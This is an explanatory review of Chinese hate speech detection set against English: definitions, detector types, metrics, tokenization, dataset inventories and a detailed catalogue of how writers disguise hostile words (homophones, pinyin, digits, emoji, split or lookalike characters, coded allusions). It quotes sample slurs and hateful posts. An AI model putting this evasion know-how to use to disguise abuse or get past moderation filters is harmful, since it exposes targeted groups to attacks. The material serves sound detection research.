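# Detecting Hate Speech in Chinese: Linguistic Difficulties and Resource Gaps Compared with English

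## What hate speech detection is, and how Chinese is written

Hate speech detection means automatically identifying language that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, gender, region or sexual orientation. Online platforms use detectors, which label a text as hateful, offensive, toxic or none of these, to help decide which posts to remove and which to send to a human moderator. Researchers use them to track hostility toward a group over time. Most of this work began with English. Chinese, here meaning written Mandarin, has a script that works differently from an alphabet, and several of the differences affect how software recognises hostile words.

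### Hate speech, offensive language and toxic language

Hate speech attacks people as members of a group. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, give the example XX地方的人素质真不行, roughly "people from place XX are really ill-bred", which attacks people for where they come from. Offensive language is rude or insulting whether or not it attacks a group. For example, 你真傻, "you're so stupid", insults only one person. Toxic language is the umbrella term for hate speech, insults, harassment and profanity. It covers both of those examples as well as 我会让你付出代价, "I will make you pay for it", a threat that contains no rude words and targets no group. This broad use of the term comes from Google's Jigsaw unit, which applied it to comments likely to make people leave a conversation.

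Offensive language is not a reliable sign of hate speech. In *THOS* (2023), a labelled collection of Twitter posts, about 55% of the hateful posts contained no offensive language. *THOS* contrasts a joke about somebody's sunburn after a beach party, which is not hate speech, with a joke about other people's skin colour, which in most contexts can be.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, treats hate speech as a type of offensive language. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) uses "toxic" only for vulgar or profane text, which need not be abusive or hateful, a narrower meaning than Ren and colleagues give the word. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets and found no definition in 23 of them.

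The definition of hate speech affects how many posts count as hateful. HateXplain, an English dataset, sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) counted the offensive posts as not hateful, which left 594 hateful posts in a test set of 1,924, or 31%. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) counted them as hateful, and the share rose to 59%.

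The proportion labeled hateful changes even more in an older dataset. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had people label about 25,000 tweets. The majority judged only 5% to be hate speech and 76% to be merely offensive. Dang and colleagues merged the two labels, which made 83% of their dataset hateful. They warn readers to keep the merger in mind when comparing datasets. This matters even more when comparing languages, because a reader cannot easily check what the labels meant.

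### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector is a word list. The software searches each post for entries such as 傻瓜, "fool", and blocks the post if it finds one. Ren and colleagues mention a public Chinese list of 14,000 entries. The method is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone can see why a post was blocked. But a writer can get past it by spelling a word differently, and an overly broad rule can stop a harmless remark like 快给我解毒, "hurry up and detox me". Davidson and colleagues gathered their tweets using a list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech, so the 5% also measures how rarely a listed word signals hate.

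A fine-tuned model learns from examples instead. Developers start with a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns by filling in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. They add a final layer that outputs a label, then train the model on posts that people have marked as hateful or not. Because the model represents each word using the words around it, it can, unlike a list, distinguish two uses of the same word. But it also learns patterns specific to its dataset. Paschalides and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, one of them a small relative of BERT, on single English datasets and tested them on others, where their scores fell by up to 54 points out of 100. Differences in definition explain only part of such a fall, since the datasets also differ in where the posts came from and how the builders chose them. *xList-Hate* (2026) adds that classifiers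 often learn shortcuts, such as relying on a word that happens to appear mostly with one label in one dataset.

A prompted model is a general language model that is given an instruction, and perhaps a definition of hate speech, and answers without further training on the task. Ren and colleagues say such models handle implied meaning better but are costly, slow and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Telling a prompted model which definition to apply does not reliably bring its answers closer to human labels. When Paschalides and colleagues added a dataset's own definition to the prompt, up to 28% of a model's answers changed, but agreement with the human labels improved significantly in only 29% of the comparisons and fell in just as many.

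### Counting errors

Take 100 posts, of which 20 are hateful and 80 harmless, and a detector that gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that the detector fails to flag, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%.

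Macro-F1 combines both kinds of error. The F1 score for each class is twice the number of correct answers, divided by that same figure plus all the errors that involve the class. This gives 24 / (24 + 8 + 16) = 0.50 for the hateful posts and 128 / (128 + 8 + 16) = 0.84 for the harmless ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would be 76%, lower than the 80% for a detector that passed every post. That detector's macro-F1, however, would be only 0.44. A high overall F1 can also hide errors on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90 but mislabeled almost 40% of the hate speech.

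Macro-F1 has its own weakness, because it changes with the make-up of the dataset. Suppose the same detector, with the same 40% and 20% error rates, is run on 100 posts of which only five are hateful. It catches three, misses two and raises 19 false alarms, and its macro-F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.55. Real scores also vary widely between datasets. GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored between 0.68 and 0.98 on the four English datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used. Given that spread within English, a Chinese score of 0.75 next to an English score of 0.85 is very weak evidence that Chinese is harder.

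All these measures rely on the human labels being correct, so it matters whether the annotators agreed. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement among several annotators exceeds chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If annotators agree 85% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.70. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Ren and colleagues treat 0.8 and above as high and under 0.4 as poor.

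### Characters, components and sounds

Chinese writing uses characters, each of which normally stands for one syllable and one unit of meaning. Most words consist of two or more characters. A reader needs to know a few thousand characters, and China's standard list has 8,105.

Most characters are made of recurring parts called components. 河 "river" and 湖 "lake" share the three short strokes on the left, which stand for water. The rest of 湖 is 胡, and both are pronounced *hú*. A component can hint at meaning or sound, but the hints to sound are unreliable. Taft (2026) points out in *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin* that only a small percentage of characters sound identical to the component that is supposed to give their pronunciation, and that children have to memorise the link. Components also let writers alter a character's shape while keeping it recognisable to human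 readers.

Chinese has many more homophones than English, where words such as "right" and "write" sound the same but have different spellings, because Mandarin has few distinct syllables. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, count about 418, or 1,298 if one distinguishes the tones, the pitch patterns that tell one word from another. Dutch has over 12,000 syllables, according to *Masked Syllable Priming Effects in Word and Picture Naming in Chinese*. About 3,500 common characters share the Mandarin syllables, an average of more than eight characters per syllable, or nearly three if the tone must match as well. The distribution is uneven, and more than twenty characters are pronounced *jiā*, including 家 "family", 加 "plus" and 佳 "good".

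Pinyin is the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, which China adopted in 1958. A mark over the vowel shows the tone, as in *māo* "cat", *máo* "hair" and *mào* "cap". Children learn to read with pinyin, and most people type with it. When somebody types *yi yi*, the software offers a menu of words with that pronunciation, including 意义 "meaning" and 异议 "objection", as Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*. People often pick the wrong word by accident, and they can do so on purpose just as easily.

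Taft describes an experiment in which native speakers saw two characters and had to say whether they sounded identical. They were wrong 5.2% of the time when only the vowel differed, and 27.8% of the time when only the tone differed. A disguised spelling may therefore work on people even if the tone is off, and a detector has to match sounds loosely too if it is to recover the original word. But loose matching can mistake harmless words for insults. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) gives the example of 干净 (*gānjìng*), "clean", which is mistaken for 杠精 (*gàngjīng*), an insult close to "troll".

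Mainland China and Singapore write Chinese in simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones. Simplification merged some characters, so converting between the two scripts is not always one-to-one. Simplified 后, for example, stands for both traditional 後 "behind" and 后 "empress". A word list in one script will miss many of the same words written in the other.

### Words without spaces, and tokens

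Written Chinese has no spaces between words. The string 研究生命起源 means "to study the origin of life", with 研究 "study" followed by 生命 "life", but its first three characters also form the word 研究生, "graduate student". Finding the right boundaries is called word segmentation. Older methods counted words, so they had to segment the text first and could make errors in doing so.

Language models work with tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Some Chinese models treat every character as one token. Others use byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes (a Chinese character usually takes three) and joins neighbouring pieces using rules learned from how often they occur together. In English, spaces keep those pieces inside words. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), the lack of marked word boundaries in Chinese poses a particular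 difficulty, since any character may be a word or part of one.

Consider the sentence 这件事很有意义, "this matter is very meaningful". A model that reads character by character gets seven tokens:

这 / 件 / 事 / 很 / 有 / 意 / 义

A tokenizer whose vocabulary also holds the common strings 这件事 "this matter" and 意义 "meaning" produces four:

这件事 / 很 / 有 / 意义

Now replace 意 with 异, "different", which has the same sound and tone. If the vocabulary has no entry for 异义, the last token breaks in two:

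这件事 / 很 / 有 / 异 / 义

The token for "meaning" is replaced by two tokens that appear mostly in other contexts in the model's training data. A Chinese reader would recognize a typo and keep reading.

Si and colleagues trained small models to sort news titles by subject, then replaced some characters in the test titles with random ones of the same sound. With 7.5% of the characters replaced, the character-by-character model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 63.1%. With 37.5% replaced, it fell to 25.2%. The model with longer tokens fell almost exactly as far, to 25.7%. In the character-by-character model, a substitution changes one token but never how the text is split. The wrong characters therefore seem to cause most of the loss of accuracy, although the broken split is easier to see.

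*Broken Tokens?* (2025) provides similar evidence. Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model from Alibaba, lost only two to four points on two Chinese tests when it had to read ordinary text one character at a time. When Si and colleagues added a word-segmentation step to their models, average performance changed by 0.3 points or less, which suggests that missing word boundaries are also a smaller handicap than one might expect. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) still defends segmentation for settings with too little computing power to run a large model.

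A model can also avoid the problem by using pronunciation instead of characters. Si and colleagues converted the text to pinyin before splitting it into tokens, without marking which homophone was meant. Accuracy stayed at 63.3% however many characters they replaced, and the method lost less than one point on clean text. News titles are an easier test than abusive posts, though, because a title's other words still reveal its subject, while the altered word in an abusive post may be the only hostile one. A newer option is to process text as single bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that a large model converted to bytes made one error in 24,252 attempts at copying characters, compared with three for the original model. This shows that it can tell characters apart, but not that it can recognize which ones sound alike.

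Ren and colleagues hold that Chinese poses its own difficulties, more because of its online culture than its grammar, and that English remains the most thoroughly studied language. Three claims about Chinese need separate evidence, since any of them could be true without the others. The first is that a detector for Chinese would make more errors than one for English, even with equally good data and equal effort. The second is that Chinese has fewer or poorer datasets and lexicons than English. The third is that a moderation service covering many languages misses more hate speech, or blocks more harmless posts, in Chinese than in English.

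## Linguistic descriptions: hostile meaning carried by sound, shape and slang

To label a post, a detector has to identify its words, their meaning in context, and whether they attack a group. Disguised spelling uses sound, shape or emoji to write a word in a way that people recognise but software may not. Slang and historical allusion keep the usual spelling but give words a meaning that a dictionary may not record.

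Researchers have classified the ways Chinese conveys hostile meaning in several overlapping lists. *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes seven ways of forming toxic terms, including homophones, abbreviation, irony and metaphor. *STATE ToxiCN* (Bai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds historical allusions and stereotypes. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists eight ways of altering a hostile word, from lookalike characters to emoji. None of these lists is final, partly because one expression often combines two devices.

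### Homophones

The simplest disguise replaces a character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 河南人 (*hénán rén*), "people from Henan", a province in central China, rewritten as 贺楠仁 (*hènán rén*). The new characters mean nothing together. A reader notices this, sounds them out and recovers the original phrase, but a word list finds no match, and a language model receives a sequence of characters it has rarely seen. Because the disguise hides the target, a detector can at best label the post offensive, not hateful. The same post also replaces 太贱, "too contemptible", with 肽键, "peptide bond", a real chemistry term.

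A replacement that forms a real word is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) put such cases in a separate category in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, a study of coded Chinese in Google Maps reviews. A reviewer who writes 灰常 (literally "grey often") for 非常 ("very") leaves a clue because 灰常 is nonsense, but 炒鸡 ("fried chicken") for 超级 ("super") may leave none, especially in a restaurant review.

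Whole sentences can work this way. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025), which collected comments from the Chinese social network RedNote, quotes 大厦避风了, "this building is sheltered from the wind". Read aloud, it sounds close to the Chinese for "this idiot has gone crazy". The word boundaries also differ. 大厦, "building", takes up two characters, while the hidden insult takes up three and ends in the middle of 避风, "sheltered from the wind", so software that segments the visible text will cut the insult in two.

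In *PGLHate*, Liu, Li and colleagues cite a comment that compares somebody to freshly washed clothes, 没叠也没晾 (*méi dié yě méi liàng*), "neither folded nor hung up". This sounds like 没爹也没娘 (*méi diē yě méi niáng*), "without father or mother". The odd comparison of a person to laundry alerts a reader, but a detector that looks for odd spelling finds none.

*Liàng* and *niáng* sound similar but not identical, and Guo and colleagues say that such inexact substitutes are far more common than exact ones. Writers change the tone or swap similar sounds, such as *z* and *zh*, or *n* and *l*, which some dialects do not distinguish. Software that searches for identical pinyin will miss these substitutes.

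A homophone can also add hostility. *MMBERT* (2025) notes that users often replace 满 (*mǎn*), "full", with 蛮 (*mán*), "barbarian". Since 满 is also the character for the Manchu people, the swap can turn an ethnic name into an insult. Converting the text to pinyin without tones would undo many disguises, but here it would erase the only sign of hostility.

### Letters, digits and emoji

Pinyin lets a writer leave out the characters, but the result can be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues point out that *da ren* can stand for 打人, "to hit someone", or 大人, "adult". Initials are even more ambiguous, and *sr* fits both 生日, "birthday", and 杀人, "to kill someone". Readers work out the meaning from convention and the rest of the sentence. A detector must first determine whether the letters stand for Chinese words, since the same letters also occur in English words and abbreviations, and then identify which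 ones. The letters don't show tones, and initials also leave out the vowels.

Digits can also stand for words they sound like. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand new Chinese words, includes the harmless 886, which sounds roughly like 拜拜咯, "bye-bye". Guo and colleagues describe the use of 4 (*sì*) for 死 (*sǐ*), "to die". They also record 4万, "forty thousand", for 死完, "all dead", in which a digit replaces one character and a near-homophone replaces the other. To interpret 4万 correctly, a model has to use the number's pronunciation rather than its value.

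An emoji can replace a word by meaning, as when a skull stands for killing, or by sound, which takes more steps to interpret. One reviewer in the Google Maps collection wrote the mild insult 铁憨憨, roughly "silly thing", with a hamburger emoji. The Chinese for hamburger is 汉堡 (*hànbǎo*), and its first syllable resembles 憨 (*hān*), "silly". The reader has to name the picture in Chinese, keep one syllable and find a word that sounds similar. A model that has learned to associate the emoji only with food is unlikely to make this connection.

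Some posts mix scripts without any play on sound. Liu and colleagues cite Chinese posts containing English phrases such as "easy girl", which a Chinese-only word list would not include. A writer can also put a traditional character into simplified text, such as 樂 for 乐, "happy". Most readers have little trouble with the substitution, but a word list in simplified characters will miss it.

### Characters split, merged or replaced by lookalikes

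A writer can split a character by typing its components as separate characters. For example, 树 ("tree") becomes 木又寸 ("wood", "again", "inch"). A reader can recombine the parts by eye, but software receives three characters with unrelated meanings. Converting them to pinyin does not help, because *mù yòu cùn* sounds nothing like *shù*. According to *CNeo-Bench*, however, splitting in ordinary internet language is a convention for particular characters, such as 彳亍 for 行 ("okay"), and not a rule that people can apply to any character. A list of known splits could therefore catch established splits but not new ones.

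Merging works in the opposite direction. 默 (*mò*), "silence", consists of 黑, "black", and 犬, "dog", and Bai and colleagues record it as an insult to Black people. They quote the post 默我是真的很讨厌, literally "silence, I really hate it". A reader who does not know the convention has to notice that "silence" makes little sense here and take the character apart. Software has no misspelling to correct, because 默 is a common, correctly written character that also appears in 幽默, "humour". A model that represents it as one token gets no information about the components, so it can recognise the insult only if it has learned it from other posts or from explanations of it.

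Lookalikes work because people often recognise a character by its outline. Yang and colleagues give the example of 池, "pond", reduced to 也, "also", by removing the left part. In a sentence about clear water, readers fill in the missing part, but a detector receives only a very common word in an unusual place. Liu and colleagues list 蒻痣 as a lookalike for 弱智, "feeble-minded". The first character is the original with a component added on top, but both characters also sound the same as the originals. Pinyin would therefore recover 弱智, but not 池.

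Disguises also make text somewhat harder for people to read. Yang and colleagues used software to alter sentences in each of their eight ways, then asked four native speakers to rate the results for readability from 1 to 5. Traditional characters averaged 4.5, full pinyin 4.4 and homophones 4.2, while pinyin initials and split characters averaged only 3.5. These averages somewhat overstate readability because the researchers had discarded sentences rated under 3.

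### Ordinary words, stereotypes and historical names

Toxic neologisms are new words, or old words with a new sense, whose hostile meaning is widely shared but not apparent from the literal one. Bai and colleagues list 小仙女, "little fairy", which some writers use for women they consider selfish or hypocritical and others still use as an endearment. Readers tell the two uses apart by tone, topic and who is speaking. A word list either misses the insult or blocks the endearment, and a fine-tuned model needs labelled examples of both.

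Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai, describes how internet users shut down debates by answering the other side's remarks with a single character, such as 典 ("typical"). The character names no group and is not rude. Whether the reply is hostile depends on the post above it, which is missing when a detector processes one comment at a time.

To understand other expressions, a reader has to know the story behind them. In the twentieth century, some people from Henan stole manhole covers to sell, and 井盖, "manhole cover", became a way of calling people from the province thieves. Bai and colleagues also discuss the name 冉闵, Ran Min, an ancient ruler who ordered the killing of the Hu, peoples from the north. The post 神州不止一个冉闵, "China has more than one Ran Min", contains no insult and names no living group, so a reader has to know what Ran Min did and infer that the writer approves.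 A detector that uses a large language model may have the historical facts from its training data and still miss the approval.

Swearwords can also lose their hostility. In *Swearwords reinterpreted*, Li, Dou and colleagues asked 20 Chinese university students about new swearwords and compiled 26 common forms. They found 3,162 uses of these forms in 14,435 posts from 2015 and 2016 on Douban, a social network popular with young people. One form, 逗比, comes from a vulgar sexual term but now means a funny person, and the writer of one post finds such people charming. A detector that classifies 逗比 by its origin will wrongly flag such posts.

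### Comparison with English and Korean

Most of these devices have English counterparts. Li and colleagues mention "WTF" and "p.i.s.s.", the latter written with full stops to get past censorship. The table compares the main forms.

| Chinese form | Nearest English form | Peculiar to Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| Homophones | Respelling by sound, "seggs" for "sex" | No, but more common |
| Pinyin and its initials | Acronyms, "WTF" | Initials shared; full pinyin has no close match |
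| Digits read aloud | "gr8" for "great" | No |
| Emoji chosen for sound | A bee for "be" | No, but probably more common |
| Split or merged characters | "vv" for "w" | Yes, apart from other languages written in characters |
| Lookalike characters | "0" for "o" | No, though there are far more characters to choose from |
| Traditional characters in simplified text | None close | Yes |
| Foreign words mixed in | Foreign words in English posts | No |
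| Ordinary words with a hostile sense | "Snowflake" | No |
| Historical allusion | "Deus vult", a crusaders' cry used against Muslims | No |

None of these studies counted the forms in comparable Chinese and English posts, so the judgements of what is more common are based on how the two scripts work. Yang and colleagues argue that Chinese offers more ways to alter a word because it is a more complex language system than English, but Chinese could offer more ways without being more complex overall. When an English writer respells a word, the result is usually not in the dictionary, so a spellchecker can at least flag it, but a Chinese writer who picks another character from the typing menu still produces a correctly written character, and sometimes a correct word. English has similar puns ("whale oil beef hooked", said quickly, contains a swearword), but they are much easier to make in Chinese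 because it has so many characters for each syllable.

Writing "vv" for "w" only superficially resembles splitting a Chinese character, because the parts of an English letter have no meaning, whereas the insult in 默 depends on the meanings of its components. Slang and allusion pose much the same problem in both languages. English has dog whistles, expressions that seem innocent to most people but carry a specific message for insiders, and detecting them also requires knowing who uses them and why. Being able to read the script is not enough to understand the allusion in either 冉闵 or "Deus vult".

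*Comparing online hate speech in China and Korea* (2025), published in *Chinese Language and Discourse*, compares actual hate speech in Chinese and Korean, covering more than 32,000 sentences with about 860,000 words and other tokens. It uses statistical tests to find words unusually frequent in one set of texts, then examines those words in context.

Hostility about gender was more direct in the South Korean material. It included verbal attacks on physical characteristics, and terms built with recurring word endings and similar patterns that had become a recognisable hostile style. The Chinese material relied more on metaphors and homophones that evoked gender issues indirectly. Racial hostility in South Korean posts was mainly aimed at migrants and foreigners in the country, while Chinese posts focused on situations abroad and used them to affirm a collective identity. Regional hostility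 in South Korea concerned rivalry between regions and the dominance of the capital, while in China it was linked to economic gaps and ethnic tensions.

The finding about gender fits the idea that the Chinese script encourages indirect attacks, since Korean uses an alphabet. But the two countries also differ in platforms, moderation and arguments about gender, any of which could also explain the finding. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Korean speakers disguise words too, altering their sound and shape in Google Maps reviews so that only insiders could read them. The difference in targets may matter as much for detection as the difference in form. Training data about hostility toward local immigrants would do little to prepare a detector for Chinese posts about events abroad.

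### Did censorship encourage these forms?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the prevalence of homophones and emoji in Chinese to "intensive lexicon-based censorship". If a platform blocks posts that contain listed words, a writer can replace one with a homophone and lose few readers. Once the platform adds the new spelling to its list, the writer picks another. Weener and Chang (2026), in *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, summarise research on political posts that fits this account. Chinese censors permitted criticism of individual officials but suppressed posts that might lead to collective action, and activists responded with homophones, metaphors and coded language.

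Guo and colleagues found that the offensive comments in their collection were often attempts to get past moderation, while the harmless ones with similar spellings typically came from wordplay or typing errors. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) shows the same disguises in gambling advertisements, such as 扑客 for 扑克, "poker". Advertisers have an obvious reason to avoid filters and little reason to be playful, although a language model wrote these advertisements in imitation of real ones.

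But disguised swearing is older than the internet. Li and colleagues note that Chinese writers have long used 鸟, "bird", for male genitals because the proper word was taboo. Their counts from Douban also suggest that word blocking alone does not explain the disguises. The ordinary written form of one common curse, 他妈的, appeared 454 times, its near-homophone 特么 243 times, and its initials, TM or TMD, 130 times. Writers could evidently post the plain form, yet many chose a softer one. Li and colleagues attribute such choices to solidarity and a shared identity among young users.

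Gao's *Chinese Internet Language* attributes the distinctive language of young internet users to the constraints of the computer and their wish to construct identities. A report by the American radio network PRI (2013) describes the fun of reviving forgotten characters with new meanings. *CNeo-Bench* contains many harmless abbreviations that censors would have no reason to block, such as *yyds*, which stands for a phrase of praise.

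These forms also occur beyond the reach of China's censors. In 2024, protesters in Taiwan called their movement 青鳥 (*qīngniǎo*), "bluebird", which looks and sounds like 青島 (*qīngdǎo*), the place where they gathered. Weener and Chang say the protesters wanted to avoid moderation on Threads, a social network whose American owner, Meta, had announced that its platforms would show users less political content. The reviews that Wan and colleagues studied concern businesses in the United States. The reviewers may have used these forms because they feared retaliation or social pressure, or may have brought the habit from Chinese platforms.

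Censorship is therefore a plausible reason why such writing spread, but it isn't a necessary one. Any filter gives people a motive to write this way, as do taboo, politeness and boredom. The linguistic studies described here can't measure how much censorship contributed, because they neither follow the same words before and after a platform blocked them nor compare similar users under different rules.

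### What descriptions leave open

A linguistic description can establish that a form exists, but not how often people use it or how often a detector misses it. A memorable example can also make a rare form look typical. Wan and colleagues provide one of the few frequency estimates. They read 5,391 reviews of American restaurants that contained at least one Chinese character and found coded language in 19, or 0.35%. This is weak evidence about hate speech, because disappointed diners and people attacking an ethnic group have different reasons to hide their meaning. The reviews also date from 2022 or earlier.

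Wan and colleagues then searched a much larger set of reviews for coded words they already knew, adding new ones as they went, and collected 900 coded reviews. They gave these reviews 961 labels, including 625 for homophones and only 34 for changes of shape. The Douban counts show a similar imbalance, with just four uses of a swearword written with a bare component. Writers therefore seem to disguise words by sound much more often than by shape. But both studies started from expressions that the researchers or their informants already knew, so they would tend to miss new or obscure ones. Of the 184 distinct coded expressions in the Google Maps collection, 111 appeared only once.

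An unfamiliar spelling may be either a disguise or dialect, and it can be hard to tell which. Wan and colleagues had to make this decision and at first mistook 里格楞, an ordinary Beijing expression, for code.

Much hostility is also open. *Asymmetric discursive struggle* examined over 37,000 Weibo posts and comments about a Nigerian man's attack on a Chinese nurse in 2020, and found writers using animal names for Black people. A detector could recognise those words without analysing homophones or character components, though it would still have to distinguish the insults from posts about animals.

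## Counts of datasets: what exists in Chinese and in English

Three reviews from 2024 and 2025 counted hate speech datasets across several languages, and all three found more in English than in any other. One found a single Chinese dataset, one found at most 17, and one did not look for any. An inventory of only Chinese datasets, published in January 2026, has 33 entries. Much of the difference between the Chinese counts comes from how the researchers searched and what they counted as a dataset.

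### Three reviews and their search methods

The largest count is in *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024). They searched three databases of research papers for work published up to March 2022 and compared the results with an online catalogue of hate speech data. Of the 2,533 papers that matched their search terms, 341 introduced a total of 492 new datasets. English accounted for 298 of these, or 61%, and Arabic came second with 37. Yu and colleagues list the most common languages down to Hindi mixed with English, which had 17. Chinese is not on the list, so it had at most 17. They included only papers written in English, which would exclude any dataset described only in Chinese-language papers.

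Yu and colleagues found that English was the most common dataset language even among researchers in countries where it has no official status, while most datasets in other languages came from places where those languages are spoken. They suggest this is because English datasets reach more users and better tools exist for making them.

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started with 143 candidate datasets and kept the 75 that were documented, obtainable and about hate speech. Of these, 29 (39%) were in English. The review covered only Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, so it provides no count for Chinese.

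Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages, including 55 in English and one in Chinese, *SWSR* (2021), a collection of Weibo posts about sexism. The Chinese count is clearly too low, because the review omits COLD, a 2022 dataset of offensive language, and ToxiCN, which Lu and colleagues published in 2023, although other Chinese researchers have reused both repeatedly.

The search method probably explains the omissions. Wang and colleagues took most of their datasets from the online catalogue that Yu and colleagues had consulted. They then searched Google Scholar for papers from 2023 onward, using English keywords and reading the first three pages of results. COLD appeared too early for this second search. ToxiCN fell within its dates, but the ToxiCN paper has "toxic" in its title, and the keywords included "hateful" and "offensive" but not "toxic".

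### Is English losing its lead?

Tonneau and colleagues report that the share of datasets in English fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues found no such decline and suggest that differences in scope and method may be responsible. Tonneau and colleagues ran a separate Google search for each language, which produced 43 of their 143 candidates. Wang and colleagues searched with a single set of English keywords, so they were more likely to miss datasets in other languages.

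The two teams also seem to have measured different things. Tonneau and colleagues' figure for 2023 equals the English share of all 75 datasets, which suggests they tracked a cumulative share. Wang and colleagues compared the share in each year, leaving out years with three or fewer datasets. A cumulative share that starts at 100% can fall for years even if the yearly share is constant after that. For example, if the first four datasets are all in English and each later year adds ten, four of them in English, the yearly share stays at 40% while the cumulative share falls from 100% to 57%, 50% and 47%.

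Yu and colleagues' yearly figures fit both accounts. Almost all datasets before 2017 were in English. After 2018, the languages outside the top five together gained almost as many datasets each year as English did. Other languages therefore caught up somewhat around 2017 and 2018, but there is only weak evidence that English's share has kept falling since then. Neither trend shows whether Chinese was among the languages that gained.

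### What the Chinese inventory contains

Ren and colleagues searched specifically for Chinese data and listed 33 entries. These include datasets of sarcasm and profanity as well as hate speech, and some reuse posts from other entries. This table sorts them by subject and by where the posts came from.

| Subject | New collections | Reworkings of COLD or ToxiCN | Reuse of other data | Machine-generated | Total |
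|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, bias or sexism | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other offensive, toxic or harmful text | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Profanity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sarcasm | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **23** | **7** | **2** | **1** | **33** |

Sarcasm is the most common subject among the new collections, and more sarcasm datasets exist than are counted here, since Ren and colleagues listed only representative examples. Much sarcasm is harmless, such as a joke at one's own expense, so these datasets are of limited use for finding hate speech. Only three new collections deal mainly with hate speech, bias or sexism: SWSR; CDIAL-Bias, which covers social bias in conversations with chatbots; and MCIHD, a non-public set of 20,000 posts for detecting implicit hate speech. But the general datasets also contain hate speech, and ToxiCN labels it separately from other offensive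 language.

The seven reworkings make the supply look larger than it is. Together they list about 170,000 posts, but COLD and ToxiCN contain only 49,491 in total, so most of the 170,000 are repeats or altered copies. Some reworkings add new information. STATE ToxiCN, for example, marks the words that name a target and those that express the attack. But the reworkings cannot serve as independent tests. If a model is trained on COLD and tested on a reworking of it, the test may include posts from the training data, and any labelling error in the original can carry over into the copy.

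The machine-generated entry, AugCOLD, has about 1.09 million texts, 29 times as many as COLD. Its makers expanded the data partly by prompting a language model to write new examples. Ren and colleagues describe datasets of this kind as noisy and coarsely labelled. Generated text can give a detector more variety to learn from, but it does not show what people actually post and is unlikely to contain slang the generating model has never seen.

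Even Ren and colleagues' list is incomplete. Bennie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PANDA*, knew of only six Chinese hate speech datasets, and the list omits two of them: CHSD, which combines posts from COLD, CDIAL-Bias and SWSR, and a Taiwanese collection of 315,795 political texts, of which 16,976 count as hateful or offensive. It also omits the RedNote comments that Guo and colleagues gathered for their study of homophones.

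Ren and colleagues mark more than half of their entries as public, which is consistent with the 51% that Yu and colleagues found across all languages. Bennie and colleagues applied a stricter test and found that only three of their six datasets had an open-source licence. ToxiCN was not one of the three, and according to *ToxiCN Family*, a web page about the dataset, it is released for academic research. A university can therefore use it freely, but a company may not be able to train a commercial detector on it.

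### Size and label detail

The next table compares some of the main Chinese and English datasets, excluding machine-generated text. Civil Comments contains about two million comments from news websites, which Jigsaw released with toxicity ratings from paid crowd workers. The other English figures come from *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024).

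| Dataset | Language | Size | What the labels mark | Source of posts | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Chinese | 37,480 | Offensive or not, with subtypes | Zhihu, Weibo | Open |
| SCCD | Chinese | 38,999 comments in 677 discussions | Cyberbullying across a whole discussion | Weibo | Public |
| ToxiCN | Chinese | 12,011 | Toxicity, hate speech, target group, form of expression | Zhihu, Tieba | Academic research |
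| SWSR | Chinese | 8,969 | Sexism, its type, individual or group target | Weibo | Open |
| STATE ToxiCN | Chinese | 8,029 | Words naming the target and expressing the attack | ToxiCN | Public |
| Civil Comments | English | About 2 million | Toxicity and, for some comments, groups mentioned | News websites | Open |
| Davidson and colleagues | English | About 25,000 | Hate speech, offensive language or neither | Twitter | Public |
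| HateXplain | English | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive or normal, target group, words that justify the label | Twitter, Gab | Public |

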